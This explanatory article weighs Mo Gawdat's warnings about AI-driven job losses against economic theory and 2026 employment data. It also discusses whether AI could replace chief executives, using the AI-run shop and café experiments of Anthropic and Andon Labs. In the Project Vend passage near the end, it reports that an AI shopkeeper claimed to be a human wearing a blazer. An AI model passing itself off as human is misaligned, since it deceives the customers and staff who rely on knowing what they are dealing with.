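# Mo Gawdat on AI, job losses, the replacement of CEOs and universal basic income

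## Gawdat's case that AI will not create new jobs, and the economists' reply

Mo Gawdat is an Egyptian engineer, author and former technology executive who argues that artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy jobs without creating others to replace them. He joined Google in 2007 and later became chief business officer of Google X, the company's division for its most speculative projects. Since leaving in 2018, he has written books on happiness and warned about AI, beginning with *Scary Smart* in 2021. Info-Tech Research Group's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, a long interview with him, also lists him as chief AI officer of Flight Story, the podcaster Steven Bartlett's media company. His newest venture is Emma.love, a start-up he co-founded. Sharjah24's *Mo Gawdat introduces Emma at SEF 2026* (2026) describes its product as an AI platform that supports human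 relationships without posing as a therapist.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most tasks better than people, although Gawdat sometimes uses the term to mean AI that does any task better. White-collar work is office work done mainly with information, from call handling to law, finance and management. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, with no work requirement or means test. Gawdat expects many people to depend on a UBI when paid work runs short.

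### The argument of August 2025

The claim that made headlines came in August 2025 on Bartlett's podcast, *The Diary of a CEO*. Bartlett raised the usual rebuttal to fears of job losses, that technology will bring new jobs, and Gawdat dismissed it. When Bartlett asked how he could be so certain, Gawdat first said that he was "not sure about anything" and that it would be arrogant to assume he knew, then restated his view as a belief that the rebuttal was "100% crap" (unofficial transcript, The Singju Post, 2025). Burleigh's *Fortune* report two days later, *AI is gutting workforces* (2025), quotes the belief in the same words but leaves out the disclaimer.

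In Gawdat's account, machines took over heavy physical labour, and Western firms then moved much of their manufacturing to countries such as China, India and Vietnam. The West turned to services and what it called knowledge work, which he describes as handling information and sitting in meetings to produce words or designs. AI can produce both. A factory worker could retrain for an office job, but he argues that an office worker replaced by AI has no third kind of ability to use, beyond physical and mental ability. Gawdat expects plumbers and other manual workers to keep their jobs longer because robots lag behind software, but he sees this as only a delay.

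He expects jobs to go in stages. In the first, which he calls augmented intelligence, people do their jobs with AI's help and employers need fewer of them. He gives the example of a call centre that manages with 1,800 agents instead of 2,000, figures he admitted to making up, and worries about what happens to the other 200. In the second stage, "machine mastery", AI does the job with no person involved. He expects the best in each field to survive the first stage and stay "for a while". An architect with an exceptional eye, for example, might still find clients after software has learned to design a sound villa from a plot of land and a list of wishes.

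Bartlett pressed Gawdat several times about new jobs, and Gawdat twice challenged him to name one that an AI or a robot could not do. Bartlett offered his girlfriend's business, which runs breathwork retreats for women. Gawdat accepted this example, along with all other jobs in which the customer pays for contact with another human being, but replied that such jobs are few compared with, say, accountancy. He added that customers pay for the retreats out of their wages, quite possibly earned as accountants, so the surviving jobs depend on the ones that disappear. He expected the top instructors to attract the customers who could still afford a class, and those below them to struggle.

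Gawdat bases this on his view of why firms hire, which he calls labour arbitrage. In business the phrase usually means moving work to places where wages are lower. Gawdat uses it for the basic transaction of capitalism, in which an employer pays a worker one dollar and sells what the worker makes for two. He thinks this holds even when production needs materials and machines, because other workers dug up the materials and built the machines, and their employers took a margin too. An employer who thinks this way has no reason to keep a worker once a machine does the same job for less. Gawdat therefore says nothing is wrong with AI itself and blames the values of the people who deploy it.

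Gawdat counts the saving from AI only as profit for the owner and leaves out the effect of competition between employers. If one law firm cuts its costs with AI and its rivals do the same, some of the saving reaches clients as lower fees, and clients may then buy more legal work. Gawdat has described such competition himself, telling founders in Sharjah in early 2026 that competitors who used AI would overtake those who did not.

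The challenge to name one job is also weaker than it sounds, because someone in 1940 could not have listed the occupations of 2018 either. Gawdat partly concedes this. When asked whether displaced workers would move into other roles, he said he did not know what those roles were, which is a statement about what he could foresee. He was also asked whether this might be another false alarm, like those over the tractor and the internet, and replied that it could be and that he was begging to be wrong.

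### Emma.love as evidence

Gawdat's main evidence is his own company, Emma.love. In the August 2025 interview, he said it consisted of himself, his co-founder, one more engineer and a lot of AIs, and that in the past it would have needed 350 developers. A year later, he told a conference in Barcelona that the same project, if started in 2022, would have taken about 400 engineers and four years, according to the Greek technology writer Βλαχάκης (2026) in *Mo Gawdat*. He added that AI now served as marketing chief and chief of staff, and that the company was already valued at $100 million.

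These figures make it doubtful that the 400 jobs would ever have existed. Four hundred engineers working for four years is 1,600 years of work. At a total cost of $62,500 per engineer per year, which is low for skilled developers in the United States, the payroll would equal the stated valuation of $100 million, and few investors would have funded that. Gawdat said that he and his partner were building the service because they could, and that building things no longer took much money. Without AI, it is more likely that there would be no company than one with 400 engineers. If so, AI has added three jobs here and directly removed none.

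A stronger version of his argument is that if three people can now do what 350 did, existing firms with large development teams can shrink and new ones need never grow. The total number of developers would then hold steady only if the world wanted more than a hundred times as much software of this kind. That is a large increase to expect, though the ratio rests on an estimate by a founder with a product to sell, and Gawdat has given no breakdown of what the 350 would have done. The launch date has also slipped. Sharjah24 gave it as 14 February 2026, but by September Gawdat was giving it as 1 October.

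### Displacement, cheaper output and new tasks

Economists who study automation mostly treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out the standard version of this approach in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). A machine that takes over some tasks lowers the demand for labour, which they call the displacement effect. It also makes output cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend what they save on something else. This raises demand for the tasks that people still do, which is the productivity effect. New technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines, which raises demand for labour again. Employment and wages depend on the balance of these three effects. When Gawdat calls talk of new jobs crap, he is predicting that displacement will far outweigh the other two.

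Counterintuitively, this theory implies that workers can fare worst when machines are mediocre. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" technologies for machines that are good enough to replace people but too poor to make anything much cheaper. Gawdat's own account fits this description. In Barcelona he said that jobs were not vanishing as the headlines claimed and that AI had so far mainly replaced call-centre staff. He said several companies that made the switch had lost money and customers and brought people back.

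The best evidence for new tasks comes from David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, who matched eight decades of job titles to US census records in *New Frontiers* (2024). About 60 per cent of workers in 2018 held jobs under titles that did not exist in 1940. This is strong evidence against the view that the stock of human work is fixed, but weaker evidence against Gawdat, who accepts that earlier machines left people other work to move into. Many of the new titles are also specialised forms of older work, and they took 78 years to accumulate. *New Frontiers* also found that automation reduced demand for labour more after 1980 than before, while the technologies that raise demand for workers did not grow correspondingly stronger. New work has appeared in the past, but no mechanism guarantees that enough of it will appear in time.

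The benefit of cheaper output depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. Bartlett was getting at this when he brought up the steam engine. More efficient engines led nineteenth-century Britain to burn more coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Economists measure buyers' response to price by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent.

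Gawdat has remarked that, with AI, one paralegal (an assistant who does research and paperwork for lawyers) may do the work of four. If paralegals' wages are the only cost of the service, wages stay the same, and competition passes the whole saving to clients, the price falls to a quarter of its old level. If the elasticity of demand is e, clients then buy 4^e times as much. Since each paralegal handles four times as much work, the number of paralegals is multiplied by 4^e/4, or 4^(e−1). The result is very sensitive to e and to the assumption that labour is the only cost. If wages are half the cost and the other half (offices, insurance, software) does not fall, the price drops only to 62.5 per cent of its old level.

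| Elasticity of demand | Paralegals employed, if labour is the only cost | Paralegals employed, if labour is half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | half as many | about a third as many |
| 1 | no change | 40 per cent as many |
| 1.5 | twice as many | about half as many |
| 3 | sixteen times as many | about the same number |

So the optimistic story holds only if demand is strongly elastic wherever labour is only part of the cost, and if the saving reaches the client. If law firms hold their fees and keep the difference, as in Gawdat's picture of labour arbitrage, three paralegals in four lose their jobs whatever the elasticity. Demand for help with wills and tenancy disputes could well be elastic, since many people go without a lawyer because of the fee, but demand for the paperwork for a fixed number of court hearings probably isn't. Jobs lost among paralegals may also reappear elsewhere,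 because at an elasticity of 0.5 clients end up spending half as much on the service as before and spend the other half on something else. Gawdat would answer that AI will produce those other goods and services too.

Wages can rise even as a growing share of income goes to owners. Economists track this division through the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers as wages and benefits. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from the identity that the average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per unit of labour. If the share falls from 60 to 50 per cent while output per hour rises by 30 per cent, the wage still rises by about 8 per cent. In the United States, the labour share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. Autor and Kausik estimate that the decline since 1954 accounted for about 16 per cent of real wage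 growth up to 2019, because the automation that reduced the labour share raised output by proportionally more. Their result assumes competitive markets. Where firms gain their larger share through market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall along with the labour share, which is close to what Gawdat describes. Estimates from an economy with a labour share near 60 per cent are also a poor guide to one where it approaches zero.

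### If AI can do every task

Gawdat's argument looks stronger in models that carry automation to its limit. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, address the idea of new tasks directly. They break work into small pieces, such as recalling a fact or judging whether a draft is good enough, and argue that new occupations only recombine these pieces. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems, was a new job, but people were doing every step in it (deciding what they want, writing it down, reading the result, trying again) before computers existed. If machines can do all the pieces, they can do a new job as soon as someone invents it, which is a more careful version of Gawdat's claim that workers will have no other jobs to move into.

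In their model, tasks differ in complexity, and machines can do every task up to a level of complexity that rises over time. If the complexity of human tasks has no upper limit and enough tasks are highly complex, people always have work and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually pass it and wages collapse. Wages can also collapse earlier, while some tasks still need people. The tasks complement one another, so output is greatest when all of them get equal attention. Once machines can do enough of the tasks, the few that remain cannot employ everyone, and the surplus workers compete with machines at a machine's rate of pay.

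An economy with one unit of labour and three of capital illustrates this. A unit of either is equally productive at any task machines can perform, and tasks are poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Korinek and Suh's equations give the following results, with output and wages both set at 1 when machines cannot perform any tasks.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
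|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100 per cent |
| Half | 3 | 2.25 | 75 per cent |
| Three quarters | 4 | 1 | 25 per cent |
| All | 4 | 1 | 25 per cent |

Automation more than doubles the wage at first, because workers become the scarce input in a richer economy. By the time machines can do three quarters of the tasks, that gain has disappeared. With more capital, the wage holds up until machines can do a larger share of tasks, so the outcome depends on how fast capital grows relative to automation. The shift in Gawdat's definition of AGI from "any" task to "most" therefore matters, because an AI that does most tasks could leave workers better paid than ever or no better off than without machines, depending on how many tasks are left and how much capital there is.

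Korinek and Suh also simulated AI that becomes able to do everything within twenty years, or within five. Output grew about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual case, and wages collapsed as full automation approached. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), his overview of the simulations, Korinek reports growth settling at 18 per cent a year in one scenario while the labour share drops steeply. A version with workers of differing skill produces a shrinking group of superstars on ever higher pay and a majority whose labour loses most of its value, much like Gawdat's breathwork teachers. But societies can choose to reserve some jobs for humans even when machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them would keep wages growing.

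Restrepo, the co-author of the task theory, has since reached a different conclusion. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. It separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing (energy, food, science), from supplementary work, which people value but growth does not depend on (crafts, hospitality, live performance). Under these assumptions, machines eventually do all of the bottleneck work, but they may leave some supplementary work to people because computing power has better uses.

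This is the economists' most direct answer to Gawdat's challenge to name a job that AI cannot do. A person can keep a job that AI can do as long as the computing power to replace them costs more than their wage. That cost also caps the wage. If replicating someone's work would take $40,000 of computing a year, that person can earn at most $40,000, however rich the economy becomes. Total output keeps growing with computing power while pay stays capped, so labour's share of income falls towards zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computers.

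Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Suppose a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what they used to produce. In a competitive economy that already uses everyone efficiently, the move could not raise total output, so these workers must already be contributing, and earning, at least as much as they would in the zone. The argument assumes that only human skill and computing power are scarce. If workers in the zone had to bid against data centres for land and energy, their earlier earnings would no longer be guaranteed, as Restrepo acknowledges. The conclusion also applies only to workers' total earnings. Pay for a particular skill can fall sharply when machines take over the last task that needed it.

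His floor and Korinek and Suh's collapse are compatible, because the two papers measure from different starting points. In the table above, the wage under full automation is 1, the same as when machines could do nothing and less than half of its peak. Today's workers are somewhere in between. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, make this objection in their reply to Restrepo and call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert part of a job. They also doubt that owners of AI with great political power would keep paying workers what their work is worth. But they note that some work has value only because a human does it. Competitive sprinting is an example.

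Gawdat and Restrepo can both imagine machines able to do everything and an economy whose income goes mostly to the machines' owners. They disagree about the work left to people. Gawdat thinks it will be too scarce, and its customers too poor, for most people to live on. Restrepo thinks people will still be paid for some tasks as long as computing power has a price, but that this price will limit their wages. Acemoglu's and Autor's research on new tasks leaves open a third outcome, in which people keep finding work that machines do badly and wages keep rising with output.

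## His dated forecasts and what employment data show so far

Gawdat has put dates on his warnings about jobs since 2023, and most of those dates have not yet passed. The last column of the table below measures each forecast against the date he gave.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mass job losses, with whole categories of jobs replaced | Between 2024 and 2030 | Not yet due; no sign in national totals |
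| June 2023 | One person using AI does the work of ten who do not | "Next few years" | Measured gains are far smaller |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2026 | Depends on which of his definitions applies |
| August 2025 | Half of certain office jobs "being replaced already" | August 2025 | Contradicted |
| August 2025 | Signs of a wider dystopia, then a "clear slip" | 2026, then 2027 | Some signs in young people's jobs; 2027 not yet due |
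| August 2025 | Robots good enough to take over manual work | 2029 to 2030 | Not yet due |
| June 2026 | Serious effects on jobs | 2027 | Not yet due |
| June 2026 | Up to 30 per cent of jobs gone in certain sectors | 2028 | Not yet due |
| June 2026 | Robots start to replace manual workers | 2030 | Not yet due |
| September 2026 | A world unrecognisable from today's | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

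### What he said, and what others made of it

In June 2023, Gawdat told Bartlett that the world was about to see mass job losses. "It may take a year. It may take seven," he said, according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*. Fortune's *The former chief business officer at Google's moonshot division* gave the timing as "in the coming years". Nobody can call this forecast wrong before 2030, and almost any large rise in unemployment before then would seem to confirm it.

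In the same interview he said that a person using AI, rather than AI itself, would take people's jobs. Speakers often use this line to reassure people, but Gawdat did not, because he expected such a person to do the job of ten others within a few years. Those ten would be out of work unless demand grew to match. The remark describes what he later called augmented intelligence, so it is consistent with his 2025 forecasts.

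The August 2025 forecasts are harder to test. In The Singju Post's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), the "clear slip" of 2027 comes from Gawdat's answer when asked how long a coming dystopia would last. He put it at 12 to 15 years, and when Bartlett asked why, he talked about war and moneylending. That forecast is too broad for unemployment figures to confirm or refute. His claim about office jobs is easier to check. While suggesting what workers should tell their governments, he listed paralegals, financial researchers, graphic designers and call-centre agents, and said it looked as if half of those jobs were "being replaced already".

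He also expected AGI by 2026 at the latest, but he now thinks the date hardly matters under his looser definition. In Barcelona in September 2026, he said that most uses of AI need only a machine that beats the average colleague, that such machines already exist, and that the constant talk of AGI mainly helps AI companies' valuations.

The 30 per cent figure is the least accurately reported of Gawdat's forecasts. In *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), a June episode of The Diary Of CEO, he spoke of losing up to 30 per cent of jobs in certain sectors by 2028. The episode's description gives this as "30% of jobs will disappear by 2027", which leaves out the sectors, brings the date forward a year and turns an upper limit into a flat prediction. If those sectors held a fifth of all jobs, a 30 per cent loss in them would remove 6 per cent of the total. The same description also lists a chapter on how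 job losses of 10 to 15 per cent, at most half the headline figure, would reshape society.

By September he was more cautious about the present. He admitted in Barcelona that AI had so far mainly replaced call-centre staff and that several firms had brought people back. This is hard to reconcile with his forecast that half the jobs in four office occupations would go a year earlier. He explained the shortfall as a delay. Βλαχάκης reported that Gawdat thinks people in the industry already live with the changes promised in headlines, while everyone else is about a year behind because the software is still awkward to use. He compared this to personal computers, which reached a mass market only when Windows and the Mac replaced typed commands. He then forecast that the use of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, would explode within a year at most.

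### Few layoffs, and little hiring

US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 86,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). But unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent, partly because 178,000 people left the labour force. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over the previous three months, which was enough to keep unemployment from rising with almost no net immigration. One month's figure is also weak evidence of a trend in such an uneven year. Payrolls fell by 156,000 in February and rose by 214,000 in March, according to Brown's *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

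In November, transport and warehousing lost 13,000 jobs, government lost 12,000 and financial activities lost 5,000, so the losses did not fall mainly on office work either. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) attributed the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 to October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, according to Labor Department data cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. If companies' explanations are right, AI accounts for roughly one layoff in 320.

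Companies' explanations for job cuts could understate or overstate AI's effect. Goldman's count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave. But a company that names AI may be cutting staff to pay for AI equipment, without having software that does their work. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas keeps its own count, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. His firm's monthly figures also vary widely, from a record 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May to 1,265 in October. That swing might reflect changes in what companies choose to tell investors, and is unlikely to come from a steady spread of AI into office work.

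In June, Goldman also estimated that the net effect of AI, including jobs that employers never created, was to reduce employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. That is more than twice the rate of announced AI layoffs. It is noticeable beside average job growth of 71,000 a month in 2026, but still very far from mass unemployment.

AI has also created work, mostly in construction. Goldman estimates that construction employment connected with data centres has run 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022, up from its June estimate of 212,000. This exceeds the number of layoffs blamed on AI, but the two figures measure different things, and neither is a full count of jobs gained or lost. The construction work ends when the data centres are finished. Its growth fits Gawdat's argument, since he expected manual work to outlast office work, and a laid-off graphic designer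 can't easily become an electrician.

Low adoption may partly explain why employment data show little disruption so far. Only 25 per cent of US workplaces used AI in the latest Census Bureau survey, although the share exceeds 60 per cent in computing and publishing. Goldman finds that industries with higher adoption have weaker job growth (outside manufacturing) and higher unemployment. This correlation could partly reflect technology firms cutting jobs after earlier overhiring.

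### Whether the losses are only waiting

Goldman's explanation is that employers wait for recessions to lay off workers whose jobs they can automate. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that, on this view, AI could displace up to 9 per cent of workers.

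Goldman's forecast gives Gawdat some support on the direction of change but not on the date. Goldman expects the US economy to grow by 2.4 per cent in 2027 without a recession. It expects employers to keep hiring and firing little for about another year, with larger displacement after that. Gawdat expects serious effects in 2027.

The political writer Richard Hanania offers a different reason for the calm in the job market. He argues that managers keep staff for reasons that have little to do with output, such as having someone to share the blame, keeping loyal allies in office disputes and not wanting to feel like a bad person. If he is right, Gawdat's theory of labour arbitrage overstates how calculating employers are. The two explanations can also be combined, because in a recession managers can no longer afford to keep people for such reasons.

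Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has also given dates that look early. In May 2025, he predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. A year later, he was citing the Jevons paradox and suggesting that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10 per cent. His forecast runs until 2030, but unemployment is at 4.0 per cent, well below the range he predicted.

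The number of layoffs may understate the harm they do. Goldman found that people who lose jobs exposed to AI take about five weeks longer to find work, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

### Young workers

The strongest evidence of damage concerns people at the start of their careers. It comes from the monthly records of ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States, which cover millions of workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses these records to compare occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks with occupations in which it can do few. According to the paper's November 2025 version, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the first group had fallen by 16 per cent relative to the second by that September,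 while experienced workers' employment had held steady.

The latest revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), with data to June 2026, reports a 19 per cent employment gap between young people in more and less exposed occupations. This does not mean that 19 per cent of young people lost their jobs. If employment in both groups started at 100 and rose to 110 in the less exposed occupations, a 19 per cent gap would put the more exposed ones at about 89. The paper also finds no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy.

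Several details point to AI as a cause. In the 2025 version, the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to help them do it. The pattern remained when the researchers left out technology firms and jobs that people can do from home. They also controlled for shocks to individual firms, so a company that was doing badly and cutting all kinds of jobs would not create the gap. This control cannot rule out a shock that hits some jobs harder than others within the same firm. Higher interest rates may do that if companies postpone new software and marketing projects but keep their warehouses running.

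The timing raises the same doubt. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) cites findings by other researchers that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs weakened in both the United States and Britain starting in 2022. ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year, when central banks in both countries had already been raising interest rates for months. Interest rates are a weaker explanation for why the gap has kept widening since.

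A gap of this size can open without a wave of layoffs. An employer that stops recruiting graduates will soon have few workers aged 22 to 25, even if it dismisses none, because everyone in that age group leaves it within four years. National figures fit this explanation. Layoffs in September were only 1 per cent of payrolls, and new claims for unemployment benefit have averaged 195,000 a week, the lowest on record, while hiring has stagnated.

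Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same damage in unemployment. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, for June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added almost two percentage points to the rate, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

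Both results can be true, because they measure different things. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a shop job is not counted among programmers in the payroll data, but is counted as employed in the survey. Suppose 30 of every 100 graduates would normally enter exposed occupations. A 19 per cent shortfall would shut out about six of them. If five of the six found other work, unemployment would rise by only one percentage point, which is hard to detect in three months of survey data. Those five might still earn less than they expected, but the unemployment rate would not reflect that.

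The studies disagree about remote work. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was linked to whether an occupation could be done remotely. If employers are moving such jobs abroad, or prefer experienced people when nobody is in the office to train a beginner, some of the apparent effect of AI has another cause. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found their gap even among jobs that cannot be done from home, so remote work is unlikely to explain all of it.

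### Call centres, designers and developers

Payroll records offer a partial check on what Gawdat said in Barcelona. SIEPR reproduces ADP figures for customer service representatives, by age, at firms that used ADP's payroll service throughout a five-year period. After ChatGPT launched, employment fell among young workers but stayed fairly stable or continued to grow among older ones. Call centres have therefore been harmed, as he said, but they are a poor example of half the jobs disappearing, since most of their staff are older than 25. The figures cannot show how many firms replaced people and then rehired them, and they omit call centres that closed during the period.

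There is less evidence on graphic design. Goldman lists it with marketing, customer service and some technology jobs among the fields where AI is holding down employment. This supports Gawdat's choice of occupation but not his figure of one half.

Software development is a better test, because AI is good at it and researchers can count what developers produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output using AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. If the firm had wanted only as much code as before, it could have managed with half the developers.

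Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases, which are what customers pay for, by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Much of the extra effort is evidently lost between writing code and shipping a product, in steps such as review, testing and deciding what to build. If each developer accounts for 30 per cent more releases, a company could maintain its output with about 23 per cent fewer developers. That would be a serious loss of jobs, but far smaller than if one person could do the work of ten, or three could do the work of 350, as Gawdat says happens at his own start-up.

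The same study also found that downloads did not rise in line with the extra software, which supports Gawdat's view. The hopeful view of new work depends on elastic demand, and there is little sign of that so far. Unemployment among young technology workers has also risen slightly above the rate for all technology workers, which again suggests that employers are cutting back on beginners first.

### What 30 per cent by 2028 would take

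A sector would have to shrink by about 1.5 per cent every month to lose 30 per cent of its jobs between now and the end of 2028. Financial activities, which Gawdat's argument implies would be among the first sectors to shrink, lost 5,000 jobs in November. That would be about 1.5 per cent of a workforce of 340,000, but American finance employs many times that number.

The required pace is more plausible than it sounds, though. US employers hire about 3.4 per cent of their workforce each month, and since total employment is barely growing, about as many people leave. A sector with average turnover could shrink by 1.5 per cent a month by replacing only just over half of the people who leave. If Gawdat's forecast starts to come true, the first evidence would therefore probably be a collapse in hiring while layoffs remained low.

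## Whether AI will replace chief executives

Gawdat expects AI to replace chief executives as well as the people they dismiss. He raised the subject in the August 2025 interview by recalling a conversation with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on the dangers of AI. In The Singju Post's transcript, Tegmark laughs at chief executives who celebrate cutting staff and forget that AI will replace them too. Gawdat then says that AGI will be better than humans at everything, "including being a CEO". Burleigh printed the whole passage as Gawdat's own words, without mentioning Tegmark. Because Gawdat was retelling the conversation aloud, it is hard to separate Tegmark's joke from Gawdat's own forecast.

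Gawdat predicted that AI would eventually replace "most incompetent CEOs", which could mean most of the incompetent ones or only the very worst. Either way, competent chief executives would keep their jobs, at least for a while, as he said the best people in every field would. He gave no date apart from his forecast of AGI by 2026.

### Better decisions or faster ones

One of Gawdat's arguments is that if AGI does every task better than people, it will also run companies better. That is true almost by definition. But he now prefers a looser definition of AGI, a machine that beats the average colleague, and the conclusion does not follow from that one, because boards do not look for an average colleague when they choose a chief executive.

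He also argues that competition will force people to hand decisions to AI, though he has made this argument mainly about AI developers and political leaders. If one developer uses AI to design its next model, he says, every rival will do the same. Burleigh quotes him as saying that world leaders will have to hand over to AI or "lose their advantage". Applied to business, the argument is that a firm whose managers take a week to make a decision will lose to one whose software takes a second, even if the software's decisions are no better.

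Gawdat's examples come from Google. According to Βλαχάκης, he told his Barcelona audience that the company's advertising exchange was already running auctions in fractions of a second in 2007, too fast for anyone to intervene. He also recalled that when Google's systems requested another server somewhere, the staff installed it and rarely objected. No competitor could run such auctions by hand, which created real pressure to automate them. But Google has had a chief executive throughout. Software took over an enormous number of small decisions, while people still decided whether the company should be in the advertising business.

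Speed matters less for the decisions that reach a chief executive. Suppose a company needs 24 months to open a factory, and its executives spend two of them deciding whether to do it. An AI that decided instantly would save about 8 per cent of the time, because planning permission and construction would take as long as before. Gawdat's argument is stronger in trading, advertising and software, where a decision can take effect at once.

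Gawdat says AI serves as marketing chief and chief of staff at the start-up Emma.love. He says that when he messages his engineer about a new feature in the morning, the feature is often online before he gets a reply. But he still chooses the features, and he did not list chief executive among the posts held by AI. A start-up run by its founders is also weak evidence about large companies, whose chief executives spend much of their time dealing with other managers, investors and regulators.

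### Simulated companies and real shops

In 2024, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at the University of Cambridge had 344 students and senior bank executives, as well as GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, each run a simulated car company. Players tried to raise the company's value without a virtual board firing them. The researchers reported in *Harvard Business Review* that GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, but that the board fired it sooner than it fired the best students. GPT-4o coped badly with sudden shocks, such as the collapse in demand during the pandemic.

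Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put the company's Claude model in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Unlike the chief executive in that simulation, Claude faced customers who constantly tried to talk it into discounts. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI in real businesses, built the equipment and stocked the shelves. The first shopkeeper, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. Employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

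Anthropic then switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, gave the shopkeeper customer records and a web browser, and let it always see what it had paid for its stock. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes, which Anthropic compared to rediscovering the value of bureaucracy, was a rule that the shopkeeper must research prices and delivery times before making an offer.

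Anthropic also put the shopkeeper under an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which also lost the shop revenue. It refused more than a hundred requests for leniency towards customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of its chief executive.

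The boss and the shopkeeper ran on the same model, so they shared many of the same weaknesses. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. This is a problem for any company that hopes to replace several layers of management with one model, because the layers could do little to catch each other's mistakes.

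Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses in 2026. In these businesses, a lead agent acts as chief executive and passes work such as purchasing and customer messages to other agents, according to Fortune (2026). People still do the physical work.

One of these businesses is a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, started in April with a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Within about a month, Mona had spent more than $16,000 and taken $5,700 in sales.

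Some of that spending was on setting up, but the café was still unprofitable in November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the fees for running the AI equalled or exceeded its takings. A human manager's salary would also use up the revenue from ten sales, so the AI is probably cheaper than the person it replaces, and the café's main problem is a lack of customers. Nobody can tell how much of that is the AI's fault without a human manager running a similar café on the same budget.

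Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 to run a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, at a profit. Luna effectively acts as the shop's chief executive, choosing the stock and setting prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). In April, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By September, $60,000 was left, according to a visitor's account in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At that rate, the money would run out about a year into the shop's three-year lease.

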